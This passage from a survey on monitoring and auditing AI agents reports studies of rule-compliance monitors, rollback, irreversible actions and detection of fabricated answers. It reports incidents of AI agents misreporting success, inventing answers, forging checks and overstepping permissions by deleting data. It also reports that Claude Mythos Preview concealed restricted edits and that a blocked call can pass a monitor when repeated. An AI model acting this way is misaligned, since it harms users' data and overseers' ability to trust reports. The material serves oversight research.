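AgentLTL uses the same rules to score finished runs and to block tool calls. Before each call, it adds the proposed call to the trace and checks whether the result is a bad prefix for any rule. If so, it can block the call before the breach happens. It checks response rules that have no deadline only at the end of the run.

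Its compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the agent kept:

compliance = 1 − weight of broken rules / weight of all rules

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, with loops, branches and repeated processing of list items. The tools did simple arithmetic, so the correct sequence of tool calls and the correct answer were always known. In one setting the software only scored the runs, while in another it blocked calls that broke a rule and sent the agent a warning. Each model made 360 runs per setting.

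| Model | Compliance, scoring only | Compliance, block and warn | Correct answers, scoring only | Correct answers, block and warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 50.8% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 43.3% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 55.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 98.9% | 84.2% |
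| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 94.4% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 82.8% | 76.7% |

Scoring only the outcomes would have missed many departures from the required procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94.4% of runs without blocking, but it passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls, partly because models combined calls that the procedure required one after another.

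Blocking raised compliance for five of the seven models, but it raised the share of correct answers for only two. That share rose by about two percentage points on average because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved a lot, while the other five models did worse. A developer who looks only at compliance could easily miss these declines.

A third setting ended the run after three breaches of the same rule. In this setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly in 32.5% of runs, compared with 78.6% when it could keep trying. Many of its breaches were mistakes it could correct after a warning.

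#### Repeated and reversed calls

How AgentLTL treats a repeated call depends on which rules apply. Its rule for the overall sequence requires specific calls in order but allows extra ones in between. Its rule for call counts often requires an exact number, so a single retry breaks it. Any call on the wrong branch breaks the branch rule, even if the agent immediately backtracks and takes the right one. A designer who wants to allow retries should replace exact counts with upper limits.

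If the agent's next call uses the same tool and arguments as the blocked one, the block-and-warn setting treats it as a deliberate override and lets it through. Agents did this after at most about 4% of warnings, depending on the type of rule. This exception may be acceptable for advice, but it would be a serious flaw in an approval rule, because an agent stuck in a loop would get past the block on its second attempt.

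AgentLTL does not treat undos specially. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent halfway through a transaction can leave the system in an inconsistent state. Their test environment never required a rollback, so the results don't show how well blocking works when an agent must finish an undo.

### AgentPex: rules taken from the agent's instructions

Writing temporal rules takes expert time. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. The rules cover the agent's messages, the order of actions, forbidden pairs of calls and permitted arguments. AgentPex also predicts a plan and a final state for the task. Language models then score how well the run meets most of these requirements, from 0 to 100. The overall score is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the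 lowest score on a critical requirement.

Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 customer-service traces from τ²-bench, in which the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini. Of the 58 Claude traces with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation.

Of the 723 violations counted for Claude, 449 were cases where the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The instructions forbade this, but it did little harm. It was more worrying that Claude skipped 30 checks of whether a change had worked, and that o4-mini changed accounts without the required identity check seven times. The three models had similar overall outcome scores, which did not reflect these differences.

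In one trace, a customer had seven flight reservations and asked the agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and got a perfect outcome score. AgentPex gave it 85, partly because it never looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. The expected procedure included repeating an earlier call, which a monitor that counts every repeat as unnecessary would have penalised.

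AgentPex sorts violations of rules about order into three levels of severity. The worst is a forbidden call that succeeded, followed by an attempted violation that the agent corrected, and then an attempt caught before execution. The agent gets credit for a correction, but the violation still counts. The judge's instructions don't mention undos, but a forbidden call that succeeded appears to stay in the worst category even if the agent later reverses it.

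The check for forbidden pairs, which uses ordinary code, is weaker because it examines only consecutive calls. If the rules forbid a cancellation directly after a refund, the sequence refund, lookup, cancellation still passes. A retry between the two calls can also hide the pair. The plan check penalises missing and misplaced steps but has no rule for repeated ones, so their treatment depends on the judge.

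Human reviewers checked 13 violations that AgentPex had flagged in the agents' messages and found no false positives, though the sample is small. AgentPex's message scores predicted task failure only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.68. Evaluating a trace costs about two cents and takes 139 seconds, which is cheap enough for auditing finished runs but too slow for checking each action before it is taken.

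### Plan-compliance scores for coding agents

A coding agent's instructions often contain a recommended plan, such as finding the fault, reproducing it with a new test, patching it and validating the patch. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how well agents follow such plans in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models. Their score has three parts:

coverage = planned phases that occur in the run / all planned phases

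order = most phases whose first occurrences are in the planned order / all planned phases

fidelity = all planned phases / all phases that occur in the plan or the run

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Revisits don't lower the score, because coverage and fidelity don't depend on how often a phase occurs and order uses only first occurrences. Run A, run B and the run of 100 failed rounds each score 1 on all three parts with the plan L, P, V. The score avoids the unfair penalty of the strict alignment, but it also can't detect a loop or a missing final test.

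The score penalises phases outside the plan. Liu and colleagues count running a project's existing tests as such a phase unless the plan includes it. Two of the models often ran these tests and scored lower on fidelity as a result, although the tests are useful for checking a patch. A skipped phase, by contrast, lowers the scores for both coverage and order.

Higher compliance was associated with success for two of the four models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. For DeepSeek-V3, the relationship was too weak to be statistically significant. GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly more closely in failed runs than in successful ones, though this difference wasn't significant either. It tended to skip the reproduction phase on easy tasks and follow the full plan on hard ones.

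Following the plan sometimes caused agents to loop. In 31 cases across the four models, an agent reliably solved an issue only when it had no plan. Liu and colleagues inspected such issues and found that the instruction to reproduce the bug had led agents to write faulty tests. The agents then kept patching the program to satisfy those tests. Overall, however, removing the plan lowered every model's success rate, and repeating the plan every five steps raised it.

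Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using compliance as a signal, not as a target to maximise. If an agent departs from a recommended plan, a reminder is usually enough. But the agent has no authority to skip approval and identity checks, so a developer should mark them as mandatory in the agent's instructions and have the monitor block any call that would violate them, however often the agent repeats it.

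## Checking what an undo leaves behind

An undo can't erase a breach of a safety rule, but it may still repair the damage. To find out how much it repaired, a monitor has to check three things separately:

- The world is everything outside the model that the agent can change, such as files, databases, accounts and other people's inboxes.
- The context is the text the model works from, including the results of its earlier actions.
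- The log is the trace that other people and programs rely on.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always restore an agent's context by cutting off the later text. Whether it can also reverse the agent's effects on the world depends on what the agent did. An undo should never roll back the log, because the log may be the only evidence of the abandoned attempt.

| World | Context | Log | What can go wrong |
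|---|---|---|---|
| Still damaged | Error removed | Complete | The agent builds on damage it can't see |
| Restored | Still describes the undone work | Complete | The agent relies on files or results that no longer exist |
| Payment already made | Restored to before the payment | Complete | The agent pays again |
| Restored | Restored | Error removed | Nobody knows to look for lasting effects |

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the repeated payment with a simulated bank. They restored an agent to a point just before a transfer that had already gone through. In all ten trials, the agent made the transfer again under a new reference number, and the bank paid out twice. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates.

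### A clean history over a damaged world

Some software that manages an agent's history replaces failed steps with corrected ones. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when the history is corrected this way but the error's effect remains. In their tasks, an agent looks up values and enters them in a grid, such as a weekly plan. They froze 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value, left that value in the grid and prepared four versions of each run's history. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each version. The researchers measured recovery as the share of the next two or three unfinished entries that were correct at the end.

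| History | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Cleaned: the agent appears to have entered the correct value | 43.7% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note naming the error and the correct value | 65.8% |

The cleaned history contained the correct value, yet it did more harm than leaving the history alone. The models may have treated the entry as finished and not returned to it, but that can't explain all of the loss, because most of it came from other entries. The truthful note helped partly because it supplied the correct value, which real monitoring software often won't have. A note that flagged the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect.

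In a second experiment, the researchers froze 65 tasks in simulated everyday apps just after the agent wrote to a database. They varied whether the change was in the database and whether the agent's receipt showed success or failure. The table shows how often the same two models completed the tasks.

| Receipt | Change absent | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

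The models did better when the receipt was true. False failure receipts also led to duplicates. In the 40 tasks where the original action added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs with a false failure receipt and 4% of runs with a true success receipt. Some of the difference may be due to the wording of the failure receipt, which included a statement that no data had changed.

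Both experiments created the mismatch on purpose, but it also arises naturally. Of 1,074 original grid runs that the agent declared finished, 393 contained a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed. Software that shortens an agent's history should therefore keep the record of an error until a check of the environment's actual state confirms the repair.

### How AgentRewind restores a checkpoint

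*AgentRewind* avoids this mismatch by saving the context and the agent's working folder together before each call to the model. A rewind has five steps:

1. The agent picks a checkpoint from a list and writes a note about the attempt it is abandoning.
2. The software stops the agent's process and starts a new one.
3. It returns the working folder to its earlier state by reverting edits, bringing back deleted files and removing new ones.
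4. It rebuilds the context from the log. It doesn't run the earlier commands again, so their outside effects don't happen twice.
5. It adds the notes from all abandoned attempts, and the agent continues.

The rewind can't reverse network requests or changes in external services, or restore the state of programs running outside the folder. Even inside the folder, it doesn't restore empty folders or most file permissions, and it leaves files that hold passwords and keys as they are. If the agent makes a private file readable by everyone, a rewind may restore the file's contents but leave it readable by everyone.

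One of the published runs shows why a monitor should compare file contents. An agent that could not rewind had to preserve six deliberately malformed test files, but it overwrote them with valid ones. It later created new malformed files, which the program correctly rejected. A check of the program's behaviour would have passed, although the original files were gone.

### Rollback with and without a lesson

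Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, also restore the world and the context while keeping a lesson from the failed attempt. Their system uses a separate model call to decide whether to roll back and further calls to choose the checkpoint. The table compares success rates when parts of each system are missing. *AgentRewind* used 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, while Yu and colleagues used simulated science experiments with DeepSeek-V3.

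| World restored | Context restored | Lesson kept | *AgentRewind* | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 87.8% | 76.8% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 51.2% | 69.4% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 65.9% | – |
| No | Yes | Yes | 43.9% | – |
| No | No | Yes | – | 70.5% |
| No | No | No | 62.2% | 67.9% |

Keeping the lesson added 37 percentage points in one system and seven in the other. The tasks and models differ, but the randomness settings may also explain part of the gap. The AgentRewind tests ran GPT-5.4 with as little randomness as possible. At that setting, an agent restored without a note will tend to make the same choice again because it reads the same text as before.

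Restoring the context but not the world produced the lowest figure in the table, 43.9%, well below the 62.2% for agents that never rewound. This fits the result for cleaned histories. A lesson alone did no such harm in Yu and colleagues' tests, where the context still described what the agent had done.

A lesson can become false after a rollback. Suppose an agent finds a key in a drawer, picks it up and then rolls back to before it opened the drawer. "The drawer contains a key" is still true, but "I have the key" is not. Yu and colleagues therefore keep facts about the environment, the history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure, but leave out the agent's current state. If an observation depended on an undone action, they treat it as something to verify again. A monitor can apply the same rule to any note that survives a rollback.

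### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Whether an undo can restore the world depends on the kind of action.

| Class | Example | Best available undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a private file | Restore a saved copy | Nothing, if nobody else used the file |
| Compensable | Charging a customer | Refund the charge | A charge and a refund, and perhaps a fee |
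| Irreversible | Emailing private data to an outsider | None | The recipient has the data |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. Deleting a public post fails the last condition, because people may already have read it.

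Meeting the first condition often requires preparation. Deleting a database destroys the information needed to rebuild it, so before acting, the tools in *CoAgent* (2026) save whatever is needed to undo the action. They label payments and external emails as unrecoverable.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents use. They found that 203 of these tools change something, and rated 115 of those as irreversible. These ratings are rough. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help, only 75 ratings stayed the same, and most of the others became more severe.

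#### Compensating transactions

The idea of compensation comes from databases. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long transaction split into steps T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each with a compensating step C₁, C₂, C₃. If T₃ fails, the system carries out

T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

Other people may see the effects of T₁ and T₂ before the system compensates for them. Sagas have this limitation by design, and *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) concludes that compensation is weaker than prevention for payments, messages and disclosures. SagaLLM, a version of sagas for agents summarised in *POLAR* (2026), prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure.

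In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the trip falls through, the agent can cancel the bookings, perhaps for a fee, but it can't unsend the email. Atomix therefore holds the email until the rest of the work is final. The researchers tested several methods on 500 workflows that failed or were cancelled, where the email should not have gone out.

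| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classed | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Two other methods also held the email back and sent none. The result for the misclassified email shows how much such systems depend on a correct list of irreversible actions.

After a failed transaction, Atomix gives each effect one of three labels, a scheme any monitor could copy. An effect is "clean" if compensation worked and "leaked" if an irreversible action had already gone out. It is "unresolved" if compensation failed, left a cost behind or was unavailable.

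*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back an agent's effects until it has checked the whole task. Until then, the agent works on a copy of the local files and its outgoing messages wait. Cordon stopped the forbidden effect in all 45 workflows designed to break a rule, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14. After releasing a message, Cordon can only record what happened and support compensation. Neither system can control actions that bypass it.

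Rollback of any kind is rare in research on agents with lasting memory. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found it in only 27 of 435 works, and rollback of external effects in even fewer.

#### Restoring too much

An undo can also erase good work done after the mistake. In eight of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, someone else edited a file after the agent did. Restoring the agent's saved copy erased the later edit every time. A method that removed only the agent's change preserved the later edit in the four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both edits affected the same line, and the method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

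The same thing happened in a database, where the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted both. The database then matched its original state exactly, so the undo would have passed a comparison with that state. A monitor must therefore check that the agent's change is gone and that later changes by others remain.

### What a check of the final state misses

A run can cause harm along the way and still end in exactly the same state as a harmless one.

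| What the agent did | Final state | What may remain | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a customer record, then deleted it | The record is private | Copies that people made | Access logs for the time it was public |
| Placed a duplicate order in a retry, then cancelled it | One order | A cancellation fee or a second delivery | The supplier's order history |
| Opened a folder to everyone, then closed it | The original permissions | Copied files or new accounts | Permission history and access logs |

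Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measures the difference by counting effects. Let n be the number of times an effect should happen, x the number of times it did happen, and ℓ the number still in place at the end. A final-state check tests only whether

ℓ = n

but doing the task exactly once also requires

x ≤ n

If the agent places a duplicate order and then cancels the duplicate, n is 1, x is 2 and ℓ is 1. The final-state check passes even though the agent ordered twice.

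Li tested how often agents repeat an action after a timeout or similar fault in six simulated services. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. They duplicated it in 56% of runs when the first request was still on its way. Across all models, agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

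### An audit in five steps

1. *Keep a log that the agent can't change.* A program between the agent and its tools should record every request before passing it on, then every reply. It should only ever add entries, and a rollback should appear as a new entry. Zheng and colleagues propose a log at this point but haven't yet tested their design.
2. *List every change.* Because a trace can differ from what happened, the list also needs the records of the services involved. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, let a check return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false". A request that timed out should count as unknown until a service's records settle it.
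3. *Match each undo to its action.* The match should use an identifier, such as a charge number.
4. *Compare the states before and after.* The comparison should cover contents, permissions and balances, and allow for later changes by other people.
5. *List what remains.* Each change should end up as intended, fully reversed, compensated with something left over, irreversible or unknown.

#### A timed-out payment

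In this invented case, an agent has to charge a customer $120. For every charge, the payment provider emails the customer and takes a $4 fee, which it keeps even after a refund.

| Time | Event | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent requests the charge with reference R1 | Agent log |
| 10:01 | The request times out | Agent log |
| 10:02 | The agent lists the charges and finds none | Agent log |
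| 10:03 | The agent requests the charge again with reference R2, and it succeeds | Both |
| 10:05 | The delayed request R1 also succeeds | Provider |
| 10:09 | The agent lists the charges, finds two and refunds R1 | Both |
| 10:10 | The agent reports that the customer has paid once | Agent log |

A final-state check finds one $120 charge in place and wrongly passes the run. Counting the successful replies in the agent's log also gives a wrong answer, because they include one charge and one refund, which would mean the customer paid nothing. The provider's records show the charge missing from those replies.

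The refund has the reference R1, so it belongs to the first request. Matching it to the most recent request would wrongly link it to R2.

The business is $4 short. One charge should have left it with $120 − $4 = $116, but it has $240 − $120 − $8 = $112.

| Change | Matching undo | Result | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge R2 | None needed | As intended | The $120 payment |
| Charge R1 | Refund at 10:09 | Compensated | A $4 fee, and a charge and refund on the customer's statement |
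| Email about R1 | None | Irreversible | The customer may think they paid twice |

The audit therefore accepts the payment but records a duplicate, and someone should explain the second email to the customer.

The agent checked the list of charges at 10:02, before it retried, but this couldn't have helped because the list looks the same whether a request is lost or late. Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem in general. To finish the task when a request is lost, the agent must eventually resend it, but a request that was only late could still arrive after that.

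A known time limit would solve the problem. If a request can take effect at most Δ after the timeout and the list of charges lags by at most λ, the agent can safely check after waiting

Δ + λ

With a five-minute limit and a one-minute lag, the agent would have waited until 10:07, found charge R1 and had no reason to retry.

Reusing R1 for the second request would have been faster, if the provider acts on each reference only once. In Li's tests, letting agents attach such a reference to every request cut the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the reference off its first attempt or changed it for the retry.

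The timing of the audit matters too. At 10:04, the provider's records contained a single charge, so nothing looked wrong. An audit then should have listed R1 as unknown and stayed open until the provider confirmed what had happened to it.

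## Detecting false recoveries and hidden reversals

An audit can show what an undo left behind, but people may not think to audit a run that seems to have gone well. Some failed runs look like recoveries, and others look as if nothing went wrong. The table lists five such patterns, the forward-only assumption that hides each one, and the record that would reveal it.

| What the agent does | Assumption that hides it | Record that reveals it |
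|---|---|---|
| Invents an answer after a tool fails | A passed stage stays passed, so the lookup counts as done once the agent moves on | The tool's full output, and an independent count of what it should have returned |
| Reports success over an unrepaired error | Progress never falls, so the best earlier result stands in for the current one | A check of the state after the last change |
| Passes over an error in silence | A passed stage stays passed, so sound later steps seem to confirm earlier ones | A list of errors, with evidence of repair for each |
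| Reverses a change so that the final state looks untouched | An undone action left nothing behind | An action log that the agent can't edit |
| Says that an undo is impossible when it isn't | An error is never repaired, so nobody tries | The list of saved versions, and a trial restore on a copy |

### Answers invented after a tool fails

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke agents' tools and compared the agents' answers with the truth. The agents did 30 tasks using real files, databases, a command line and a local web server. The test software introduced one of nine faults at a chosen tool call. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on about half of retries, and the other six never cleared. Every task had another route to the right answer, so the agents could in principle recover.

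Four models made 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A language model then sorted the final answers into three classes. An answer counted as invented if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
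| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 recovered about equally often, but their success rates don't show how they failed. When Haiku didn't find the right answer, it invented one about half the time, compared with about one time in six for DeepSeek.

The type of fault mattered too. Agents invented an answer in 38.3% of runs where a tool was set to return only part of the data, compared with 15.3% of runs where the system denied permission. In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half of the rows. The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of partial data, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool's output didn't change.

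To check that the content of the reply caused the difference, the researchers varied only that content and kept the point of failure the same. Agents invented answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial.

#### What retries reveal

Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times invented an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. The number of retries partly reflects which fault occurred, so this difference doesn't by itself show that retrying prevents invented answers. A call that returns partial data doesn't visibly fail, so those runs fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent does. When the system denied access, agents invented answers in 11% to 15% of runs however often they retried.

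In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or corrupted data, the agent repeated the call at most once. A loop detector would miss these runs because their traces contain no loop, error message or backtrack, so they look like uninterrupted progress.

#### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that advises the agent after visible errors and checks its final answer. Ordinary code searches the tool outputs for the answer's main values and recalculates sums, averages and counts, much as Dubey's checks do. A language model then judges only whether the answer addresses the question. If the answer fails a check, the agent can revise it once.

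The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of invented ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version only asked a language model whether the answer was invented. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

With partial data, the monitor lowered the share of invented answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It took no action in 224 of those 324 runs because it waits for a visible error. The code checks don't help much either, since a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received. To catch missing data, the monitor needs to know how much data should have arrived. If a separate query counts 400 matching rows and the tool returned 200, the monitor can warn the agent before it calculates anything.

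### Success reported over an unrepaired error

Run B ends with a false report of success, and such reports are common among failed runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models on τ²-bench. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (36%) ended with a message claiming success. For example, an agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686, but the database contains no refund.

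Advani identified these claims by their wording, and human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

False claims made up nearly half of failures on airline and retail tasks but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. A second party who can check the result may discourage false claims or expose them early. But telecom was the only domain of this kind and had only 15 cases, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the gap.

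A second test used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps where some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. This figure comes from older models and leaves out agents that stopped without recording anything, so it isn't an estimate for agents in general.

#### Why language-model judges miss it

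Five language models served as judges on τ²-bench, trying to tell false successes from real ones under several kinds of instructions. The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.64, not far above the 0.50 expected from chance. Giving that judge the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

A simple classifier based on word counts scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. If a reviewer examined the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, half would be false successes, and the reviewer would find 72% of all false successes. In 1,000 runs, the reviewer would find about 50 and miss about 20. With the same review effort, a reviewer using the best judge would find only 13% of all false successes.

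The classifier depends heavily on wording, though. Its AUROC fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style also changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

The classifier's AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld sounds better but is less useful. It measures how well the classifier separates failed runs that claimed success from failed runs that admitted failure, and a monitor could tell these apart by reading the agent's status record. In runs that falsely claimed success, the agent mostly read data and then declared the task done, while in runs that admitted failure it more often tried repeatedly to change something. A monitor that penalises every retry would therefore rate false claims above honest failures.

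#### A rule for success claims

A monitor can ignore the agent's wording and apply the condition from the code-repair procedure, which is that all tests must pass on the submitted version. Run A meets this condition and run B doesn't, however confident its report sounds. The monitor should also run the tests itself, because an agent may write too weak a test or misread the result.

### Errors passed over in silence

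*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do after their first mistake, using 2,518 runs of command-line work, software repair and biological data analysis. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, if there was one, and a third resolved disagreements. Recovery was determined from the task's outcome, and language models judged two other measures.

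| Measure | How the researchers scored it | Share of runs with a first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | The run doesn't solve the task | 69.5% |
| No self-detection | The agent's later reasoning never acknowledges the mistake | 38.5% |
| Persistence | The agent carries on without correcting the mistake, for instance by making new ones or declaring the task done | 72.6% |
| All three | | 13.7% |

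Rahman and colleagues call the combination of all three a "failure signature", but it appears in only about one run in seven. If the three were unrelated, about 19% of runs would have all of them by chance. One likely reason for the lower figure is that agents fail in different ways in different domains. Software agents often missed their mistakes but still solved the task, because failing tests revealed the problem. Command-line agents usually noticed their mistakes but seldom fixed them.

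Within a domain, agents recovered about as often whether or not they noticed their mistake. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs either way, and command-line agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. A monitor should therefore clear an alarm only when there is evidence of the repair, even if the agent has written "I made a mistake".

These measures count an agent as not having recovered if it repairs its first mistake but fails because of a later one. They also count a mistake as unnoticed if the agent notices it but doesn't write about it. The table doesn't cover the 43% of failed runs that had no single first mistake.

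About 84% of the failed software and command-line runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself, which Rahman and colleagues call silent failures. A monitor therefore learns little from the last step alone. The figure isn't a rate of false success, because a correct last step could also be an honest message that the work is unfinished.

#### Harm and faked results in successful runs

Rahman and colleagues also searched all runs, including those that had passed, for unsafe actions. One language-model judge flagged 65 such actions, 77% of which a simple keyword search would have missed. The judge rated all 65 as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent hadn't acknowledged any risk. In one run that counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted a folder that held the only copy of a long experiment. Estimates of how many solved runs contained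 an irreversible, destructive action ranged from 3 to 14, depending on the judge.

The researchers then read the mistakes that fitted none of their 88 categories and found a cluster of deception and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task). Agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check.

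The paper gives no count for this cluster. Only 48 of the 6,967 classified mistakes fitted no category, which suggests that such cases were rare. But one of the regular categories covers fixes that only appear to pass a check, so it may include similar cases.

### Documented cases

#### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin wrote in a July 19 post, quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, that the agent claimed to have "destroyed all database versions" but that the rollback worked.

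The false statement could have done more lasting damage than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it. It would have been easy to check because, as The Stack pointed out, Replit's own quick-start guide said that a rollback also reverses database changes.

It is unclear whether the agent knew this. Lemkin thought it had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. SaaStr accused the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but also said the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks, so ignorance is a plausible explanation for the false statement. The agent later claimed that it had "panicked", but that doesn't settle the matter, because a model can produce a convincing account of its motives without access to the real cause.

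Replit responded by giving the agent access to the documentation and separating test databases from live ones. The documentation helps only if the agent was mistaken, but separate databases limit the damage whether or not it was. According to Replit's current guide, changes made during development no longer directly alter live data.

#### Hidden changes in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, provides stronger evidence of concealment. In rare cases during internal use, earlier versions of the model broke a restriction and then hid what they had done. For example, they got around limits on which files they could edit and kept the edits out of the project's change history. One workaround deleted itself after use, and the model wrote in a code comment that this was for tidiness. A check of the final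 files could miss such a change.

In another case, the model was told not to read certain records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. It submitted this answer without saying where it came from, and widened its stated uncertainty so that the result wouldn't look suspicious.

Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version of the model. This figure excludes any cover-ups the monitoring missed, and Anthropic notes that the rate may be higher in other settings. The company believes the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden goal.

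#### Overreach by GPT-5.6

An agent can be destructive without being deceptive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model goes beyond what users intend more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one of the card's cases, in which a user had approved removing three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and deleted work on them. The agent exceeded the user's permission, but this would be deception only if it had also knowingly misreported what it deleted.

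### Telling deception from error

A false statement is deceptive if the agent had the correct information and misled someone anyway. An invented answer doesn't automatically meet this test. The agent that reported $32,000 in revenue had added up its rows correctly and had received no error message indicating that half of them were missing.

| Evidence | Suggests error | Suggests deception |
|---|---|---|
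| What the agent had seen | The correct information never reached it | The trace contains the correct information before the false statement |
| Written reasoning | It assumes that the action worked | It discusses how to avoid suspicion |
| Extra actions | They serve the task | They serve only to hide something |
| Repeat runs with the missing information supplied | The false statement disappears | The false statement remains |

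No single row is conclusive. An agent can overlook information in its own trace, and its written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. Even hiding a change can have an innocent explanation, such as removing temporary files. Suppose the agent in run A lists its edits to files A, B and D but doesn't mention file C, which it changed and then restored. It may just have kept the summary short. The omission would be more serious if the user had asked for every change or had forbidden edits to file C. If the agent said it never touched file C, the log would prove that false.

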